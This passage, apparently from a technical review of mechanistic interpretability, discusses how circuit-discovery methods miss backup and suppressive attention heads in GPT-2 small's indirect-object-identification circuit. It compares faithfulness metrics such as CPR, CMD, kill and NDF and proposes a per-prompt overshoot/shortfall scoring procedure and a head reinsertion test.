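| A and N | 3.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 5.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| A and B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The circuit with A and B lacks the suppressive head, yet its score after A is ablated matches the full model's exactly. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the error appears only if K leaves A in place. When K is empty, for example, the comparison is the ordinary faithfulness test, and the mismatch is 1.5. The drop in score shows the error directly, since ablating A lowers the circuit's score by 2.0 but the full model's by only 0.5. Reporting the circuit's and the full model's scores before and after each knockout would show whether a circuit lacks backups, suppression or both.

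### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

The completeness test shows that something is missing but does not identify it. Gong and colleagues look for the missing heads with a method called conditional co-ablation. The user supplies a set S of main heads, and the method scores every other head u by

growth = E(effect of ablating u when S is already ablated) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

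E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across tokens, with each token weighted by the intact model's probability for it. For small changes, half of E is approximately the KL divergence. With two tokens, E is p(1 − p) times the squared change in logit difference, where p is the intact model's probability for the correct token.

With A as the main head, B's growth is 0.256 and an irrelevant head's is 0. N's growth is −0.064, because its effect disappears along with A's. A ranking for backups therefore puts N below the irrelevant heads, although N supplied a third of the repair. Someone looking for suppression should inspect the bottom of the list as well as the top. The low rank is a prediction from the formula, as Gong and colleagues do not report where their method ranks 10.7. But they report that 10.7 repeatedly appears near the top when they rank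 heads by the change in each head's direct effect on the logit difference, which counts lost suppression as a gain.

Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a head's own behaviour in the intact model can always find backups. Their proof constructs a model with this output:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, b is the backup's activation, and w is the change that favours the right answer. An irrelevant head n has the same activation as the backup but does not appear in the formula. When q is 1, ablating either head changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to either activation is zero. Any method that uses only a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect therefore gives the two heads the same score. When q is 0, ablating the backup removes w, but ablating n still changes nothing.

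The proof doesn't rule out other signs of backups in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers identified the IOI backups almost as well as the new method, with an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover attends to.

Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941 on the eight backups, against 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Measuring each head's effect only after ablating the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement over the standard methods comes from subtracting each head's effect in the intact model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Using those sets as S gave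 an AUC of about 0.40, which is good evidence that the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result.

Subtracting the two effects gave a high AUC, but the first eight heads in the ranking included only four of the eight documented backups, and the first twenty included about six. Dividing the effects instead did better, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the first twenty. Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction partly because a ratio becomes unstable when a head's intact effect is close to zero.

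They then tested whether the selected heads do the repairing. After ablating the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their intact outputs so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Some heads outside Wang and colleagues' list may therefore take part in the repair. Holding heads chosen by other methods caused larger falls, up to 1.97, so a large fall alone does not identify a backup.

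Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness, measured by the mismatch in the fall, from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after ablation instead lowered it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues also tested only the removal of the three name movers, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition covers every subset.

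Outside IOI, the evidence is weaker. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Ablating the heads their own method chose did more damage than ablating random ones in every model, but heads chosen by a gradient method applied to the intact model did slightly more damage on average across model families (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70).

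The method is fast enough to use as a routine check. It needs two ablation runs for each head, and with 48 prompts it took about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B. It mainly requires a reasonable set of main heads. One name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. A right-answer mask could supply the set, since it tends to keep the main supporting heads.

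### Removing sets of heads and holding others fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presents JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets of heads do the most damage when ablated together, so it doesn't require naming the main heads first. In the invented model, ablating A alone does 0.5 of damage and ablating B alone does none, but ablating both does the full 3.5.

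The method gives each head a trainable score, and each training step has three parts:

1. Draw several sets of k heads at random, favouring heads with high scores.
2. Replace the outputs of each set with their values on an altered prompt, and measure the fall in logit difference.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that damaging sets become more likely.

The set size k shrinks during training, for example from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and then 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets are likely to include a main head together with its backups, and smaller sets help distinguish these heads from one another. The final ranking sums each head's gradients over the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

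JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads at their original values, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pinning. A pinned backup can't respond to the ablation. If B stays at 0 and N at −1.5, ablating A lowers the invented model's score from 3.5 to −1.5, a fall of 5.0 that equals A's whole direct effect. Because nobody knows in advance which heads to pin, the method averages over random choices.

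On IOI, pinning reversed the order of importance:

| Heads ablated as a group | Effect without pinning | Effect with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without pinning, the backups look five times as important as the heads they back up, because ablating the name movers triggers a strong repair, while ablating the backups triggers much less. The size of this illusion depends on the replacement values. In Gong and colleagues' zero-ablation experiments, the two groups had nearly equal effects, at 0.28 for the name movers and 0.30 for the backups. Ablating both together had an effect of 1.30.

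Pinning was much less useful for training the ranking. Pinning every eligible later head lowered all of the paper's scores on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the score that subtracts damage to other tasks but lowered the rest. The evidence for removing heads in sets is stronger, since training on shrinking sets beat training on single heads on every score in all three models.

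JuntaLearner does not solve the problem of suppressive heads. In effect, it applies a right-answer objective to the heads outside the circuit, rewarding sets whose removal lowers the right answer's score. It should find backups that a mask drops, but it should rank most negative heads near the bottom, because removing a head like N raises that score.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, relate missing backups to the direction of the test. They treat connections in a model as three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Researchers can test an input by ablating it in an otherwise intact model, or by restoring it in a model where everything else is ablated. For a gate with two inputs, the results are:

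| Gate | Ablate one input in the intact model | Restore one input in the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output disappears, so the test finds both inputs | No output returns, so the test finds neither |
| OR | Output stays, so the test finds neither | Output returns, so the test finds both |
| ADDER | Output falls, so the test finds both | Part of the output returns, so the test finds both |

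A sparse mask keeps both inputs of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate, because keeping the second OR input would increase the sparsity penalty without changing the output. Chen, Zhu and colleagues combine the two directions of testing to detect both kinds of gate.

A dormant backup fits the OR gate only partly, because both inputs to an OR gate are active in the intact model, whereas the IOI backups write little in it. Copying their intact outputs into an ablated model would therefore restore little of the score. Finding them requires ablating the main heads and letting the backups recompute, as conditional co-ablation does. Head 10.7 fits the table even less well, because it lowers the output and acts only when other heads have already predicted a name.

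### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

The argument for leaving backups out is that a circuit should explain what the model actually does on the prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but an explanation of why it broke should still cite Suzy's throw. By the same reasoning, an explanation of why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" should cite the name movers, and the backups belong only in an explanation of what would happen without the name movers.

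Rushing and Nanda add that some self-repair may be a by-product of ablation. Ablation can put a model into states that no real prompt produces, and the rescaling they measured results from normalisation, not from a mechanism dedicated to repair. They also think partial repair is a limited problem for circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when some of their effect is hidden.

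The opposite answer is that an explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the model. If a developer deleted the name movers to stop GPT-2 small from copying names, the model would still do so, and a circuit without backups would not predict this. Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model on more general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began copying names on IOI too. This suggests that the backups respond to the same signal as the name movers and are normally inactive on IOI because earlier heads have already acted on it.

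Edin and colleagues make the choice depend on the causal question, which seems right for circuits. A circuit meant to describe the intact model on a fixed set of prompts can omit a backup that has almost no effect there, but one meant to guide editing or predict the effect of an ablation has to include it. Listing the backups separately, along with the ablation that activates them, would serve both purposes.

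Negative heads belong in the circuit on either view. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model, on the prompts that the circuit is meant to explain. Their share of self-repair results from this ordinary activity, so omitting them makes the circuit wrong both before and after an ablation.

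## Scoring a circuit so that missing suppression shows

In the two-head example, the full model scores 3.5 and a circuit without the suppressive head N scores 5.0, so the circuit's normalised faithfulness is 5.0/3.5 = 1.43. If higher faithfulness is always considered better, this circuit ranks above the full model. If the target is 1, the extra 0.43 counts as an error, so leaving out N worsens the circuit's score.

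### Two summaries of one curve

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has a score for each of these readings. Faithfulness depends on how large the circuit is, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots it against size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = area under f(k)

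CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is meant for finding what helps with the task, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) for reproducing the model. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid. CPR rises without limit as faithfulness increases past 1. CMD penalizes a faithfulness of 1.43 exactly as much as one of 0.57, because both are 0.43 away from 1.

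The two scores together reveal how much a method overshoots. Let O be the area by which the curve rises above 1 and S the area by which it falls short. Then

CPR = 1 + O − S

CMD = O + S

and therefore O = (CPR + CMD − 1) / 2. This works only if both scores come from the same circuits. The benchmark usually builds different ones, from the signed ranking for CPR and the absolute ranking for CMD.

The benchmark's first comparison included one learned mask, a method by Li and Janson that trains the circuit to preserve the model's behaviour. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 0.97 and its CMD 0.03, so it barely overshot if both scores used the same circuits. Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients had the same CMD but a CPR of 1.85, so the mask looks about half as good by CPR alone. Mueller and colleagues call the mask's lower CPR unsurprising, since it was trained to preserve behaviour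 and not to find only helpful components.

The winner of a contest can also depend on which score is used. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that, on private test prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, an entry that averaged the edge scores of four methods had the highest CPR, 2.43, while the entry by Nikankin and colleagues had 1.89. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues did better on CMD, but only by 0.02 to 0.03, so CMD hardly separates the leading methods on this task.

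### The dispute over negative edges

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components. The better a method recognises a strongly suppressive edge, the earlier ranking by absolute score adds it to the circuit, which can worsen the method's CMD.

The four-head example, in which N subtracts 1.5, bears this out. The table measures both areas over circuits of zero to four heads.

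| Order in which heads enter | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, N (signed ranking) | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 2.0, N, 1.5, 1.5 (absolute ranking) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2.0, 1.5, N, 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The absolute ranking is worse on both scores, although it ranks N higher than the other two orders do. Those two have the same CMD, even though one adds N before the last supporting head and the other adds N last. So CMD penalises overshoot but doesn't necessarily reward a method for including the suppressive head.

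The objection works well against the ranking rule but less well against measuring the distance from 1. According to Arad and colleagues, contestants could submit a separate circuit for each size instead of a list of scores, so a method can set the circuit size at which a suppressive edge enters.

CPR has the opposite problem. Edin and colleagues' own method, GIM, has an average CPR of 2.13, against 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task, but the two are level on CMD. They suggest that GIM is better at telling negative edges from positive ones. If so, GIM gets a higher CPR because it detects suppressive edges more accurately and keeps them out of the circuit for as long as possible.

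### How much of the leading score is overshoot

Matryoshka Attribution, which learns its ranking by maximising the logit difference, came first on the benchmark's leaderboard. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test prompts, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

In the decomposition above, S can't be negative, so a CPR of 5.6 requires an overshoot area of at least 4.6. The part of the curve below the line at 1 can contribute at most 1 to any method's CPR. At least 2.65 of the 3.65-point lead over the runner-up must therefore come from overshoot, unless the runner-up's circuits do worse on average than the empty circuit.

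Arora and colleagues name two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so overshoot at some sizes can make up for shortfalls at others. CPR also gives every percentage point of size the same weight, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the range, and those with up to 1% account for about a hundredth. A random ordering scores about 0.25 only because the largest circuit is the full model. Their alternative, compactness, doesn't reward overshoot because it measures only whether the right answer leads, but a circuit without N still gets the full score.

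Vaidyanathan and colleagues used public test prompts to compare the released Matryoshka circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's twelve model-task pairs. The circuits consisted of whole heads, MLP layers and the input embedding. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve pairs was 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution and 9.1 for JuntaLearner; a perfect score would be 12.

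A total of 1.0 means an average CMD of about 0.92. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, random orderings had a CMD of about 0.72, which would give a total of about 3.3, though the comparison is loose because those orderings ranked edges instead of nodes. Matryoshka's rankings have a worse CMD than random orderings because their faithfulness rises so far above 1. They are clearly not worse than random at finding the components that support the answer. Their faithfulness curve rises earlier than JuntaLearner's on these twelve pairs, and they score better than JuntaLearner's when the score ignores everything above 1.

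Vaidyanathan and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but the leaderboard arithmetic supports the same conclusion. But JuntaLearner's better CMD is not evidence that it finds suppressive heads, since its training favours supporting ones.

### Necessity, task specificity and early recovery

Faithfulness asks what a circuit can do without the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a score for how much the model depends on the circuit, which they call kill:

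kill = (full-model score − score with the circuit ablated) / (full-model score − score with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every candidate component. The invented model with main head A, negative head N and backup head B shows that kill and faithfulness detect different omissions.

| Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness | Faithfulness capped at 1 | Kill |
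|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| A and N | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| A and B | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, N and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kill is low whenever the backup, B, is missing, whether or not the circuit includes N. Faithfulness differs from 1 whenever N is missing, whether or not the circuit includes B. Capping faithfulness at 1 stops rewarding overshoot but also hides it, because all four circuits then score the same. If larger circuits are penalized, the cap even favours leaving N out.

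Kill can also be higher when a circuit omits a suppressive component. In the two-head model without a backup, ablating A leaves a score of −1.5, so the kill of A alone is 5.0/3.5 = 1.43. Adding N to the circuit lowers the kill to 1.00.

The second new score, net, measures task specificity. A circuit might have a high kill only because it contains parts that every task needs, so net subtracts the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks:

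net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

The cap prevents a circuit from getting extra credit for doing more damage than ablating everything. The floor at zero prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting damage to another. The net score is useful for someone who wants to switch off one behaviour and leave the others alone, but it can penalise a general head such as 10.7. Ablating that head also damages other tasks where suppressing a copied word helps, and each such task in the comparison would lower the circuit's net score.

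The third addition, the circuit recognition score (CRS), summarises any of these curves across sizes:

CRS = Σ w · min(1, h) / Σ w

Here h is the curve's value at each tested size, and w is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the components therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

The way faithfulness curves are summarised can change which of two curves scores better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues plot two such curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest size onward, while in the other, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit holds about 1% of the components and then overshoots.

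| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The decomposition gives the late curve an overshoot area of about 0.03 and a shortfall of about 0.02, and the early curve a shortfall of 0.06 and no overshoot. The late curve fails at every circuit size below 1%. This barely affects its score on a linear scale, but those sizes make up about a third of a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%. The reversal therefore comes mainly from the weight on small circuits, and CRS would not have penalized the late curve for overshooting.

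None of these scores was designed to reward finding suppression, and the results suggest that they discourage it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by three standard methods, first by absolute effect and then by signed effect, which puts negative heads last. Across fifteen model-task pairs, the signed ranking had higher average faithfulness, kill and net scores for all three methods. For exact single-head ablation, faithfulness rose from 0.50 to 0.59, kill from 0.56 to 0.64 and net from 0.40 to 0.47. An absolute ranking fills places in small circuits with negative heads, which add little or nothing to these scores.

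### Errors that cancel between prompts

CMD compares averages over prompts, so it misses errors that cancel out across prompts. In the four-head example, suppose N instead subtracts 3 on half of the prompts and nothing on the other half, which still averages 1.5. The full model then scores 2 on the first half and 5 on the second. A circuit that drops N and one of the heads that add 1.5 scores 3.5 on every prompt, which is also the full model's average.

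| | N active | N inactive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's score | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Circuit's score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Error | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| KL from full model | 0.082 | 0.013 | 0.047 |

The ratio of the averages is exactly 1.00, so this circuit contributes nothing to CMD. It is nevertheless wrong by 1.5 on every prompt, and wrong in a telling way, because it overshoots exactly where the missing head acts. Many evaluations have this weakness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, divides the circuit's average recovered score by the model's. (In full, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) combines this ratio with a test that ablates the circuit itself, much like kill.)

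Counting the prompts on which a circuit outperforms the full model doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports this share and tests whether it is at least half. None of the circuits from naturally trained models passed, and all except the IOI circuit did much worse than the model. The share is worth reporting, since a value near 100% is a clear sign of overshoot. But the circuit in the table outperforms the model on exactly half of the prompts, as a perfectly matched circuit with small random errors would.

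A per-prompt score avoids the cancellation. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for circuits that explain the model's answer to a single question, so they cannot average over prompts at all. Their score, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), is

NDF = 1 − min( |model's score − circuit's score| / |model's score − model's score on an altered prompt|, 1 )

The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls equally whether the circuit's result is too high or too low. It reaches 0 when the error is as large as the change caused by altering the prompt. If the altered prompt scores 0, the circuit in the table gets 0.25 where N is active and 0.70 where it is not. The average of 0.48 shows a mismatch that the ratio of averages completely hides.

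Wu and Barez show why the ordinary ratio is a poor choice for single prompts. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on three multiple-choice marketing questions. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Model | Model on altered prompt | Circuit | Ordinary ratio | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
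| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the second question, the circuit scores below the model, even though a ratio of 1.32 would normally indicate overshoot. The ratio exceeds 1 because the model does better on the altered prompt than on the original, which makes the denominator negative. Overshoot should therefore be measured by the raw difference between the circuit's score and the model's. Even when averaged over 152 astronomy questions, the ordinary ratio fluctuated widely with circuit size.

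There is also some evidence that a high NDF identifies circuits useful for changing the model. Wu and Barez took 50 prompts such as "The doctor said that", where GPT-2 small strongly prefers "he" to "she", and switched off gender-related features in each prompt's circuit. The preference fell by an average of 0.91 logits for the 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8, and by 0.32 for the other 23. The high-NDF group also started with a slightly stronger preference (3.44 against 3.09), so the comparison is not fully controlled.

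NDF still has two gaps for detecting suppression. It discards the direction of the error, and it treats all errors beyond the limit alike. Suppose a circuit keeps all three supporting heads and drops only N. It scores 5 on both kinds of prompt, so its NDF is 0 where N is active and 1 where it isn't. Its average NDF of 0.50 is slightly better than the cancelling circuit's, although its mean KL is higher, at 0.119 compared with 0.047.

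### A scoring procedure

No single number in these examples is enough, but a few simple measurements cover most of the failures. The procedure below combines them.

1. Choose the circuit sizes in advance, and compare only circuits of the same size.
2. Score every circuit on prompts that played no part in choosing the mask, its penalty or its threshold.
3. On each prompt, compute the KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary, and the error e, which is the circuit's logit difference minus the full model's.
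4. Report the average KL, the average overshoot, the average shortfall and the share of prompts with an overshoot, all without a cap.
5. Repeat the scoring with a second kind of replacement value, because rankings of circuits can change with the ablation.

The two averages in the fourth step are

overshoot = average of max(0, e)

shortfall = average of max(0, −e)

Subtracting the shortfall from the overshoot gives the error in the average score, and adding them gives the average size of the error. For the circuit that cancels between prompts, the overshoot and shortfall are both 0.75. For a circuit that drops only N, the overshoot is 1.5 and the shortfall is 0. Reporting the overshoot and shortfall separately distinguishes these circuits, whereas CMD can't distinguish the first and NDF barely distinguishes either.

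Vaidyanathan and colleagues already make a similar split across circuit sizes, dividing CPR into the area below 1 and the area above it. Splitting the error prompt by prompt is a proposal. An overshoot remains a reason to look for missing suppression, but it doesn't prove that any is missing.

The score should cover the whole vocabulary because even a per-prompt logit difference can miss an omitted component. In the earlier prompt, "Mary" has 49% of the probability and "John" 1.5%. If a circuit drops one head that lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1.5 and another that lowers the logit of "John" by the same amount, the logit difference is still exactly right. But the two names together now have 82% of the probability instead of 50.5%, and KL is 0.26 nats. Researchers have used KL to train and score circuits for years.

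However, KL alone can make a circuit look better than it is. For the two kinds of prompt in the example above, the mean KL is 0.49 for the empty circuit and 0.047 for the cancelling circuit. On a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, the cancelling circuit scores 0.90. Someone reading only that figure would probably accept the circuit, even though the signed errors show that it is off by 1.5 logits on both kinds of prompt.

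Testing a circuit on prompts that weren't used to choose it guards against picking one that scored well by luck. As a control for their search method, Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits for each astronomy question and kept the one with the best NDF. Between about 50,000 and 200,000 edges, out of 386,713, these random circuits outperformed circuits built by a standard gradient method. Some of that advantage must come from keeping the best of ten. With a single question there are no other prompts to test on, but paraphrases of it could be used.

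For ordinary tasks, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues separates its data more strictly than a random split would, because its private IOI prompts use names and objects that never occur in the public data. Geng and colleagues also used separate prompts to discover and evaluate circuits.

The test set should also include prompts on which suppression changes the answer. For GPT-2 small, these could be false statements that the model is likely to copy, prompts on which its predictions are uncertain, and prompts that it gets wrong. Each group needs its own row in the results, since averaging over all prompts would hide effects that appear on only a few. This is a proposal, but earlier experiments on copied falsehoods and on the model's errors give good reason to expect a difference.

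Matching circuits by size requires a common unit, because some methods select edges and others select whole heads. Mueller and colleagues count a head as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a component as the same fraction of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, a head in the first layer counts as 409 edges, head 10.7 as 39 and head 11.10 as 2. Including both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, therefore adds 41 edges, or 0.13% of the total. That is more than the benchmark's smallest circuit can hold (32 edges), but it is a small part of a circuit with 1% or more of the edges. Lack of room therefore can't plausibly explain why a circuit of several hundred edges omits both heads.

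*MechRL* uses random circuits of the same size as a control, to check that a circuit's success depends on which edges it contains and not just on how many. It also checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had already identified, and whether ablating it destroys the behaviour. A circuit without N could easily pass the random control and the ablation check, so these two checks complement the signed errors but can't replace them.

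Even with all these measurements, a mask may leave out heads that a single metric does not detect. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on IOI in which different combinations of ablation and metric each found a different part of the known circuit, and none found all of it. The list of candidate heads should therefore come from tests on individual heads as well as from the circuit's overall score.

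### Putting omitted negative heads back

A reinsertion test asks whether a particular head explains the circuit's errors. It begins with the full model. The user ablates each head in turn on the test prompts and lists those whose removal raises the logit difference, either on average or on one group of prompts. In GPT-2 small, that takes 144 ablations. For every listed head that the circuit lacks, the user then does the following:

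1. Return the head's output as it was in the full model, and record the change in KL, overshoot and shortfall on each prompt.
2. Return the head again, but let it compute its output from the inputs it receives in the circuit.
3. Return other omitted components with the same number of edges, as a control.
4. Fix the head's gate at 1 and retrain the rest of the mask at the original size.

The first two measurements can differ because a negative head needs something to suppress. If the copied output improves the match but the recomputed output doesn't, the circuit probably also lacks the connections that determine what the head suppresses. The control is necessary because the full model matches itself perfectly, so adding components tends to improve the match eventually, whatever those components do.

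In the simple two-head model, the test gives a clear answer. Returning N lowers the overshoot from 1.5 to 0 and KL from 0.021 to 0. The example with two kinds of prompt is harder:

| Circuit | Scores (N active, N inactive) | Overshoot | Shortfall | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting heads | 3.5, 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.047 |
| With N returned | 0.5, 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.091 |
| With the third supporting head returned | 5.0, 5.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.119 |
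| With both returned (full model) | 2.0, 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Returning N alone nearly doubles KL, and returning the missing supporting head alone raises it even more. Only returning both repairs the circuit, so testing one head at a time by KL alone would wrongly suggest that the circuit is better without N. The last step therefore retrains the mask with N fixed in place and room for enough heads, so that training favors restoring the supporting head that N had been offsetting.

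A circuit limited to two heads has no room for N and all three supporting heads, so retraining at that size still can't produce a perfect match. The fair comparison is then between the version with N fixed and the best circuit of the next size up, trained with N's gate free. If the version with N fixed matches the model better on the test prompts, the original training missed a better circuit. If they match it equally well, N and some other component are interchangeable on those prompts.

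The circuit's errors can also indicate missing suppression before any head is returned to it. The error is +1.5 on prompts where N subtracts 3 and −1.5 where N subtracts nothing, so plotting the errors against N's contribution in the full model gives a line with a slope of −1. Each unit of missing suppression raises the error by one unit, while the missing supporting head lowers it by a constant 1.5. Once N is returned, the error is −1.5 on both kinds of prompt and the slope is 0. Real data would be noisier, and the slope is undefined if N contributes the same amount on every prompt. A negative slope could also come from another head that is active on the same prompts, which the control insertions might reveal.

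The reinsertion test as a whole is a proposal, but two experiments have tried something similar. Gong and colleagues added backup heads to an IOI circuit, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues added missing components to the hand-made IOI circuit. Both circuits then behaved more like the full model. Neither experiment restored negative heads to a learned mask that had dropped them.

A first test on IOI in GPT-2 small would take little compute. A researcher could start with a circuit that contains heads 10.7 and 11.10, check that it matches the full model on each prompt, and then delete both heads. The overshoot and KL should rise, and restoring the heads should reverse the change. The next test would use a mask trained to maximise the logit difference, where training removes the heads and other components may have adjusted to their absence.
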